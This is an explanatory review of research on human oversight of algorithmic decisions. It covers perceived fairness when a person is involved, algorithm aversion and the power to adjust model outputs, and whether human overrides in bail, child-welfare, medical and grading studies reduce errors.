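| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Oversees decisions in which the algorithm has low confidence | None detected |
| Wang and colleagues, work qualification | Considers each decision after the algorithm has made it | +0.09, not significant |

The rental researchers offer an explanation that fits this pattern. In their experiment, the civil servant decided with advice from the AI, whereas in the loan and work-qualification experiments the algorithm decided under a person's supervision. People may see little value in a supervisor who steps in only if something looks wrong. The loan researchers had similarly suggested that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not human. If the algorithm makes the first assessment, people may class the whole process as a machine's decision, even if a person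 checks it later.

Whether a person analyses or supervises is a separate question from whether they are in the loop or on it. If no qualification takes effect until staff have considered it, the staff Wang and colleagues describe are in the loop, but they still start from the algorithm's decision. At the fictional bank, a loan officer could read an applicant's file and form a view before looking at the score, or could see "38, refuse" first and then look for a reason to disagree. The officer is in the loop either way, and the bank could advertise both arrangements in the same words.

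Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide the best evidence that the human's role matters, because they randomly varied it within one experiment. Participants rated high involvement 0.36 points fairer than low involvement, although the official had the final say and full discretion in both. So participants were responding to whether the official would examine the case, and not only to whether the official could change the result. A bank that tells applicants its officers can override the software is describing a power that the official had in both versions, but not whether an officer will examine their case.

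However, high involvement also gave every case two analyses instead of one. Participants may have valued the second opinion more than the fact that it came from a human. This would explain why high involvement scored higher than the human alone, and why people expected it to be the most accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach could have tested this by having two officials, or two different algorithms, analyse each case independently. If two algorithms had scored as well as an algorithm and an official, the second opinion would be the better explanation.

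The work-qualification experiment doesn't fit the explanation perfectly either. A worker who reads that staff consider decisions case by case might reasonably imagine someone looking through their record, which is closer to analysis than supervision. The loan experiment is a clearer case because, in its description, a human gets involved only if the algorithm is unsure.

### Differences in the questions and descriptions

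The person's role can't explain why the rental experiment found such a large effect. A civil servant who evaluates an AI's output does no more than an official who always carries out a full analysis, and arguably does less. Yet adding the civil servant raised ratings by more than twice as much as adding the official did.

The questions may have contributed to this. Participants in the rental experiment answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness, and the researchers invited them to explain their answers in writing. A participant who has just given an AI system a low rating for benevolence may be less inclined to call the process fair. The researchers say their method could partly explain the different result.

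Participants in the rental experiment also saw a diagram of the process and a worked example, so they could hardly miss the civil servant. Most of the description in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment covered how the official and the algorithm divided the work. Workers in the qualification experiment read only one sentence about the staff, among several on who had built the algorithm, how it worked and how much the organisation published about it. They also saw a table of error rates. They had to pass a quiz on the description, so they probably noticed the staff, but the error rates and their own result were more striking.

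Real decision letters are more like the crowded descriptions. An applicant who has just read that the bank refused their loan, why, and what to do next may pay little attention to a line about an employee's role. Experiments that make human involvement prominent could therefore overstate its effect on real applicants.

### What the null results rule out

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The range of effects compatible with the data helps distinguish between these possibilities.

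High involvement raised ratings by 0.36 standard deviations in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, and low involvement raised them by 0.13. The null results in the loan and work-qualification experiments both count against an effect as large as 0.36, but neither can rule out one as small as 0.13. In the loan experiment, about 133 people read each version of the oversight description. The estimated difference between the groups was almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.24 standard deviations in either direction if the groups were equal in size. In the work-qualification experiment, the range runs from −0.13 to 0.31 points, or about −0.09 to 0.21 standard deviations.

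Detecting such a small effect takes a much larger sample. For an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of 0.13 standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.13² ≈ 930**

The loan researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, and they used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing 11 hypotheses. If overseeing low-confidence decisions had the same effect as low involvement, they would have had only about a 4 percent chance of detecting it.

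They did go further than most by calculating a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. But in such tests, the hypothesis that there is an effect usually covers a wide range of sizes, including large ones that the data plainly contradict. A factor of seven is therefore good evidence against a substantial effect of this form of oversight, but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

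Sample size can't explain the whole conflict, because the rental experiment was smaller than the loan experiment and still found a large effect. An effect of that size would have been very hard to miss among 267 people. The true effects probably differ because the experiments described different kinds of human involvement in different ways. The null results are averages, so they don't show that every applicant was indifferent to having a person involved.

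### Simple and complex tasks

People might want a human more for complicated judgements than for simple calculations. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Nagtegaal (2021) on decisions that managers make about public employees. The employees considered a human's decision fairer than an algorithm's for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, but considered the algorithm's fairer for simpler tasks. They rated the fairness of decisions made by a human and an algorithm together between the two, and not significantly different from that of decisions made by a human alone.

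The complexity of the task may help to explain why people disagree about algorithms in general, but it doesn't explain the conflict over adding a person. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that predicting crime may be the simplest of their three tasks, predicting a refugee's employment harder, and predicting success at school the hardest. In that order, the human alone was rated 0.01, 0.29 and 0.45 points higher than the machine alone, so the preference for a human did grow with complexity. But high involvement, where an official always analysed the case, improved on the machine's ratings by nearly the same amount for each task (0.52, 0.58 and 0.59 points).

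The ranking by complexity is only a guess, and the scenarios differed in other ways. A board made the school decision rather than one official, and the police scenario also involved people's attitudes to the police. The loan and rental decisions looked about equally routine, since both relied largely on records and fixed criteria, yet one experiment found no effect from adding a human and the other found a large effect.

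### Seeing one process or comparing several

Each participant in the loan experiment read about a single process, which the researchers acknowledge could have weakened the effect of oversight. People who don't see a human process and an automated one side by side may not think about the difference between them.

However, each participant saw only one degree of human involvement in all four experiments, including the two that found an effect. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants read three scenarios, but the degree of involvement was the same in each. This design could have made effects smaller in all four experiments, but it can't explain why only two found one.

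Being able to compare human and automated decisions probably helps explain the gap between experiments and surveys. Bosri and colleagues, whose participants strongly preferred human decisions in hiring and mortgages, had each person rate both kinds. Similarly, according to the rental researchers, the public employees in Nagtegaal's experiment preferred a human with an algorithm to a human alone for complex tasks only if they could compare the two. The rental researchers describe the human in that experiment as taking the algorithm's advice in one passage and as mainly supervising it in another, so the experiment can't be counted for or against their explanation. Real applicants usually meet only one process, so the smaller effects are probably more realistic.

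### When people know the result

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not state the outcome in their scenarios, so participants could imagine an official catching mistakes that would have hurt them. But Kim's loan application had already failed. An applicant who learns of the refusal and the human check together may conclude that the check did no good. And if the employee looks only at cases where the algorithm has low confidence, Kim might not know whether anyone had looked at the application.

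In the work-qualification experiment, staff involvement appeared to raise fairness ratings among workers who passed and lower them among workers who failed. The difference between the two effects was 0.42 points (standard error 0.22), just short of statistical significance. Wang and colleagues had not predicted it, and with so many combinations of factors to examine, one or two are likely to look interesting by chance. If the difference is real, a human reviewer would make the process seem fairer to the people who least need reassurance. Those who failed might take the decision more personally because a person had agreed with it.

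The rental experiment is evidence against giving this too much weight. Its participants read about a process that ends in a warning letter and still rated it much fairer when a civil servant was responsible. But they were judging someone else's case, as were the participants in the loan experiment. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked whether people would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and the answers were much the same as for the public in general, though it is easier to stay calm when imagining a decision about oneself than when receiving one.

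Only Wang and colleagues' participants believed that an algorithm had judged them, and their ratings depended more than eleven times as much on the result as on whether staff were involved. They read only one brief phrase about what the staff did, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a bank officer studied every file. A bank could test this by having an officer analyse a random half of its referred applications before seeing the score, and telling those applicants so in the decision letter. It would then need to compare applicants only with others who received the same result.

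## Does the power to override make users readier to rely on an algorithm?

In most experiments, people use an algorithm more if they can alter its output. A loan officer with algorithm aversion may ignore even a good algorithm's score, so an employer that wants its staff to use the score could let them change it. Whether decisions improve depends on how well people would have done without the algorithm and on how they alter its output.

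### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why people reject algorithms. In one, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how past business students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

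Before choosing whether to bet on the model, participants saw how accurate it had been for 15 students, how accurate they had been themselves, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although human errors in this task were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's. In another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, human errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and seeing its results still made people less likely to bet on it.

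Many of these people had just seen the model do better, but they chose it less often than people who had never seen its results. In one of the four experiments that made this comparison, the gap could have been due to chance.

Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the human from 1 to 5. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 among people who had not seen its results and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human make larger errors than the model did not consistently lower confidence in the human. People who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in both forecasters, but most bet on the human.

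People seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this compares separate experiments. If the difference holds, a loan officer may be more reluctant to use a score than a manager would be when choosing how someone else should work.

### A small power to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can change its predictions. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They read that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average, then chose between the model's predictions and their own for 20 students. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's predictions if they chose to use them.

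| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Overrule up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Move each by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Move each by up to 10 points | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 5 points | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 2 points | 68% |

The laboratory total includes a fourth group, who saw every prediction and could use it as they liked, so they didn't have to choose between the model's predictions and their own. In both experiments, people who could change the model's predictions made smaller errors and earned more than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

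Almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could change its predictions by up to 2 points as when they could change them by up to 10, although 2 points can do little to correct a prediction that is typically off by 17.5. On average, people with the 10-point limit changed a prediction by only 5.0 points, and those with the 2-point limit changed it by 1.3.

These participants chose before they had used the model, so a further experiment with 818 people tested whether the appeal lasts once people have used it. In the first round, one group had to use the model's predictions unchanged, another could adjust them by up to 10 points, and a third could adjust them freely. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80 percent of each group kept using the model in some form. Among people who had been able to adjust the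 model's predictions, 30 percent now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been able to. Some of this gap may have arisen because people who had used the model unchanged had made no predictions of their own and so had seen none of their own mistakes.

The limit on adjustments also helped accuracy. In the second round, people who adjusted by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. But errors were also smaller among everyone offered the limited option than among everyone offered the unlimited one, whichever method they picked.

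### Replications and evidence from real use

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect in a different task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, and could use a model whose average error was about 80 bikes. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51 percent chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 74 percent did. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that could not adjust the predictions and 110 in the group that could.

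Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half the participants charts of how the model used each piece of information. This made little difference: 64 percent of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't. The experiment was too small to detect a slight benefit, and participants may not have studied the charts. Still, the power to adjust had a clear effect in the same sample.

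Another replication was less successful. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared control over a model's output with control over how it was built. Letting people choose the type of algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them either one alone. A later version of the work, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the earlier findings on control over output. The effect is probably real, but its size seems to vary with the task and the participants.

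None of these experiments studied professionals at work. Experienced Claude Code users skip approvals more often but also interrupt more, which fits the idea that people delegate more when they can step in. But every user could interrupt the agent, so this pattern can't show how much people would delegate without that power.

### An algorithm or an equally accurate person

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to rely on themselves if they rejected the model, so some may have rejected it out of overconfidence. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, avoided this problem by offering a choice between the model and another person. Their 292 participants, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, did the same maths-test task with the same model. The researchers selected the other person's predictions to be within 2 points of the model's,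 and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 points on average.

Participants made predictions for 20 students and chose a source before each block of five. For 108 participants, the source's prediction was final. The other 184 could change it by any amount. Accurate predictions earned up to 15 Swiss francs, and participants got no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

People who had to delegate completely chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and those who could adjust its prediction chose it 7 percentage points more often. Neither group showed signs of algorithm aversion, perhaps because they had not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

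The increase of 7 points is much smaller than the 21 to 44 points that Dietvorst and colleagues found. One likely reason is that participants could adjust the other person's predictions too, so a general wish for control gave them no reason to prefer the algorithm. In a supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the option to adjust raised the share who chose a model over their own predictions from 46 to 69 percent, and raised the share who chose another person's predictions by nearly as much, from 21 to 41 percent.

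The evidence for the 7 points is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. That value is about what one would get by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, although each person made four. The two groups also differed in more than the power to adjust, because the adjusting group's choices had less effect on which source they got. To see how people handled a source they had not picked, Sele and Chugunova gave this group the other source 40 percent of the time, and told them so in advance.

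The power to adjust made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 points when people delegated completely and 18.0 when they could intervene (p = 0.04). Participants did not simply approve what they saw, since they changed 63 percent of the recommendations. But they did not direct their changes to the recommendations that most needed them:

| | Largest errors (at least 26 points off) | Smaller errors |
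|---|---|---|
| Share that participants changed | 60% | 64% |
| Average size of a change | 9.6 points | 11.3 points |

The small difference between 60 and 64 percent matters less than the finding that people did not intervene more often when the recommendation was badly wrong. They had little chance of knowing when it was, because they saw only the student's profile, and a recommendation is badly wrong when the student did much better or worse than the profile suggests. A loan officer with payslips that the software never read would be better able to spot such errors.

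Leaving a large error alone doesn't make a prediction worse than the recommendation, so the fall in accuracy must have come from changes that moved predictions away from the right answer.

### How use and accuracy can move apart

Giving people the power to adjust an algorithm has two effects on accuracy. More people use the algorithm, which helps if it is better than they are, but some of them spoil its output. Roughly:

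**change in average error = (u₁ × d) − (u₁ − u₀) × g**

Here u₀ is the share of people who use the algorithm when they can't adjust it, and u₁ is the share who use it when they can. The gap g is how much larger people's errors are without the algorithm, and the damage d is how much their adjustments add to the algorithm's error.

In the online experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 47% of participants chose to use the model when they could not change its predictions, and 68% did when they could adjust them by up to 2 points. In their later experiment, people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5 points and people who used the model unchanged by 18.2, so switching to the model reduces a person's error by roughly 6.3 points. At that rate, the additional 21% of participants who used the model would lower the average error across all participants by about 1.3 points (0.21 × 6.3). Adjustments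 would cancel that gain only if they added more than about 1.9 points of error per user (1.3 / 0.68). Participants moved the predictions by only 1.3 points on average, so their adjustments could not have cancelled the gain even if every change was a mistake.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, g was zero by design. The alternative to the algorithm was an equally accurate person, so using the algorithm more could not improve accuracy, and only the damage, d, remained. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one. A bank whose officers would otherwise ignore the score may gain from letting them adjust it. If its officers already have to use the score, the bank gains only if their changes are improvements, which would make d negative. That can happen, since 68 of the 280 participants in the bike-rental experiment beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions.

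In a recent bargaining experiment, people may also have preferred a kind of help that did not give them the best results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a language model. Each person played one game with each of three kinds of help. An "advisor" suggested moves that the player could change, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made moves that the player could not veto. When asked which they would want in future, 44 percent chose the advisor, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, and the rest chose none. One player who liked the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

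Behaviour differed less than these answers suggest. In games with the advisor, 72 percent of players used it for at least one proposal, and 65 percent used the delegate when it was available.

Only groups with the delegate seemed to do better than groups without AI. They scored 0.084 higher than the unaided groups, which averaged 0.537 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the unaided groups came from an earlier experiment. Zhu and colleagues believe that players with the advisor diluted its good suggestions. However, completed trades that began with AI help were worth nearly the same with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice. The experiment is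 good evidence that people like to keep the final say, but only weak evidence that they get worse results when they do.

### Why a little control is attractive

An adjustable algorithm appeals to people partly because it offers everything a fixed one does, since they can always leave its predictions alone. But that doesn't explain why so many people turn down a fixed algorithm that would earn them more money.

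Users may want the power to override an algorithm because they believe they know something it doesn't. A loan officer who has met the applicant might be right. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants knew that the model used the same information they had, but they may still have thought they could interpret it better. In that case, more freedom to correct the model should have made it more attractive, but about the same share of people chose it whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 points or up to 10. Private knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for these results, though it could matter much more at work.

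A sense of control fits the evidence better. It would explain why a small allowance is enough, why people also want to adjust another person's predictions, and why seeing how a model works doesn't have the same effect. It also fits Cheng and Chouldechova's finding that people were readier to use a model after choosing the type of algorithm, even if they couldn't change its output. But they also found that changing the inputs made no difference, which is harder to explain because that is a form of control too.

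People may also want some control over a decision because they have to answer for it. But responsibility could equally discourage them from using that control, as with the Polish clerks who feared trouble if they changed a profile. Participants in these experiments risked only their own bonus and did not have to justify themselves to a manager or an applicant, so we can't tell from the results how much responsibility matters.

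A bank could distinguish between the three explanations by randomly varying what its loan officers know, how far they can adjust a score, and whether they must later explain loans that go wrong. If private knowledge matters most, officers who have interviewed the applicant should value wide limits more than officers who have seen only the file. If responsibility matters most, the power to adjust should increase reliance on the algorithm more among officers who must explain bad loans. If neither makes a difference and even a tiny allowance makes officers readier to rely on the algorithm, a sense of control is the most likely explanation.

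People may also want to keep work they enjoy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a 2026 survey of 289 US adults, people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Many respondents were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept the right to approve it or make the final decision.

### Confidence in one's own decisions

People who can intervene may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Sele and Chugunova's participants rated their confidence in their own estimates at 48 out of 100 when they could adjust the recommendations and 41 when they couldn't, although the adjusted predictions were slightly worse. The confidence question may have meant different things to the two groups, since people who delegated completely had made no estimates of their own.

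Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were clearly more satisfied, but there was no statistically significant increase in their confidence that the method had worked well. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. The power to adjust may therefore affect satisfaction, trust in the model and confidence in the result differently.

Adding AI advice to a human decision doesn't necessarily raise confidence either. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 US adults without expertise in parole decided whether to grant it from short profiles. Each decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

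| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence score | 16.60 | 16.36 | 16.46 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |

Neither confidence nor overall accuracy differed significantly. With only 48 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. It also didn't test the power to override, because participants made the final decision in every case.

The AI also gave them no good reason to feel more confident. Daish and colleagues simulated its recommendations so that they were right exactly half the time. Someone who ignored them would have agreed with them about half the time, but participants agreed in 59 percent of cases. If they copied the recommendation in a share *s* of cases and ignored it in the rest, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.59, so *s* is about 0.18. By this estimate, people followed worthless advice in nearly a fifth of cases, with no detectable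 change in their confidence.

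## Do human overrides make decisions better?

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers override 60 of those decisions. If 30 of the overrides correct errors and the other 30 turn correct decisions into errors, the process still ends with 50 errors.

If reviewers override *n* decisions, of which *c* were errors, then:

**errors after review = errors before review − c + (n − c)**

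The total falls only if *c* is more than half of *n*, so when all errors are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. For the loan officer who changed ten of the software's proposals in a month, at least six of those changes would have to be right to improve the bank's decisions.

Even skilled reviewers can fail to reduce errors when a system is usually right. Someone who overrode this system at random would be right 5 percent of the time. The reviewers in the example are right in half of their overrides, because they correct 30 of the 50 errors (60 percent) and overturn 30 of the 950 correct decisions (about 3 percent). The total number of errors therefore stays the same. There are 19 correct decisions for every error, so overturning even a few percent of the correct ones can cancel out many corrections. The table shows how reviewers with the same skill would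 affect a worse system and a better one.

| Errors by the system per 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 25 | 105 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 6 | 31 | 35 |

The same people nearly halve the errors of a poor system but more than triple those of a very good one. Real reviewers might become more cautious about overriding a system as it improved, which would reduce this effect. But if an organisation upgrades its software without changing its review process, reviewers who used to reduce errors could still end up adding them.

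Errors rarely cost the same. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer. The share of overrides that must be right is then:

**cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + cost of the error it would correct)**

To improve decisions, an officer who changes refusals to approvals has to be right more than 80 percent of the time, while one who changes approvals to refusals has to be right more than 20 percent of the time. Applicants would consider a wrong refusal much worse than the bank does, so the two could disagree about whether the same overrides had helped.

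### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether professionals correct a system's errors. Hotline workers there decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, they began seeing a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

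Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool came into use. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

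Workers investigated 66 percent of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory because of the fault. They corrected much more clearly for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. These seem to have been good choices, because social workers who visited the families found reason to provide services in more than half of the cases with a score that was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

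The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's original records, which held the correct history even when the score did not reflect it. Someone who read those records and gave the score little weight would have made many of the same decisions. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Among calls whose corrected score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the tool arrived.

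The break-even rule can't be applied to these figures, because the researchers judged the workers against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. A worker who investigated a wrongly labelled call did not necessarily make a mistake, since the county investigated about 45 percent of all calls. The study is good evidence that people with their own source of information can limit the damage from faulty data. It is harder to tell whether they could improve on a score that was working properly, and the best evidence on that comes from the courts.

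### Bail judges against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

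The Dane County trial compared decisions made with and without a score. Showing whether overrides help requires comparing judges who saw a score with the score alone, as Angelova and colleagues did. The researchers faced two obstacles.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient algorithm simply by detaining more people. To remove this advantage, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants (83 percent, for example), starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. For every person the judge detained but the algorithm would have released, there was then another the judge released but the algorithm would have detained. The judge did better only if the first group was riskier than the second.

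The other obstacle, as in Dane County, is missing outcomes. The algorithm would have released some of the people whom judges detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved or that all of them would have.

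Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 percent of defendants with low scores, and 14 percent of those released get into trouble. A more lenient judge releases 90 percent, and 15 percent of those get into trouble. Both judges see the same mix of people, so the extra trouble must come from the additional people released. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 percent, which estimates the risk for the whole group, including people whom most judges would detain. They repeated this calculation for many cut-off scores. The method assumes that the line stays straight, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually had to be extended only a little.

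At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges underperformed the algorithm, while the other 10 percent outperformed it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main result in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

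Aims other than preventing misconduct, such as sparing a parent from jail, probably don't explain much of the gap. The law in this city did not allow judges to consider such aims, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. Working conditions may matter more. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants at length might do better.

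The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and in similar cases, so a court could not have identified them from override rates alone. The two groups had similar years of experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The difference lay in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race.

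### Why the weaker partner rarely helps

The pattern in one city's bail decisions also appears across many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

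This standard is demanding because it compares the person and the software together with the better of the two alone. If a doctor is right 70 percent of the time, software 90 percent and the two together 85 percent, the result counts as a loss even though the software has helped the doctor a great deal. It is still the right standard for judging overrides, because the alternative to allowing them is often to let the system decide.

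The result depends on whether the person or the software is more accurate. Suppose that, in 100 yes-or-no cases, a person is right in 80 and the software in 90, and that they disagree in 20. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Since the software has ten more correct answers, it must be right in 15 of the disagreements and the person in 5. A person who overrode the software every time they disagreed would be right in only a quarter of those overrides. When the person is less accurate than the software, their overrides can improve decisions only if they can tell which disagreements to concede.

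People seem to be poor at improving decisions by overriding machines. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so they checked less carefully in cases where a confident AI might be wrong.

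Doctors have had similar trouble. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who could not scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. That model dates from 2023 and its successors are much stronger, so when physicians disagree with a current model, they would probably have to accept its answer even more often to match its score.

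People can also be better than AI at a task. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, had teams check whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams working without it. This is roughly what we would expect from the meta-analysis if people were better than AI at this task. As AI improves, people will be better at fewer tasks, and general permission to override will become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy.

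### A diagnostic aid that slowly fails

Many people would keep a human reviewer just because even a very accurate system can break. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well reviewers detect such failures in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The physicians read that the system had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but during the study its accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero.

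As the system got worse, the physicians' own accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. When the system was wrong every time, they still went along with it in about four cases out of ten, although any disagreement would have been correct. Only 12.5 percent mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse. When asked directly about changes, 37.5 percent said they had noticed.

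In the first block, the AI alone would have made one error in ten recordings, but the physicians' final answers averaged 1.86 errors. Even if they caught the AI's one error, they must also have rejected 1.86 correct answers per ten recordings. In that best case, only 35 percent of their disagreements with the AI were right (1 / 2.86), and if they missed some of its errors, the share was lower still. In the later blocks they made fewer errors than the failing system, so more than half of their disagreements must have been right. The same physicians' overrides went from harmful to helpful within one session because the system's error rate had changed.

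An obvious remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. This should keep the answer from steering their thinking and give them something to compare it with. Schlicker and colleagues assigned half of the physicians to classify each recording alone, then see the AI's answer and revise their own if they wished.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52 percent right, and those who saw the answer first got 65 percent. That difference of 12.5 points has a standard error of about 7, so taken alone it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But it is no evidence that judging first protects people from a broken system.

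The physicians' initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the final answers, which means that physicians were giving up correct diagnoses. Their confidence in their own diagnoses also fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their initial judgement had not worsened. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led physicians to blame themselves for the disagreements.

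This is a single experiment with 24 people in each group, and the last block was unusual because the researchers also mismatched the sound and picture of each recording as a further sign that something was wrong. The physicians could not examine patients or read their medical histories. The experiment also tested only one way of using a first judgement. An employer could instead record that judgement and send every disagreement with the machine to a second person, so that the first reviewer could not quietly abandon a correct answer.

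### Harsh errors and biased overrides

The heart sounds were hard to classify, so physicians had reason to doubt themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the errors about as easy to spot as possible. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the work should get.

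| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, if a colleague proposed 5 | If an AI system proposed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Every proposed grade was 3 points off, and the teachers removed roughly half of that error on average. This is a modest improvement, given that they only had to count the correct answers. The experiment also made overriding look better than it would in practice, because there were no correct proposals for teachers to change to wrong grades.

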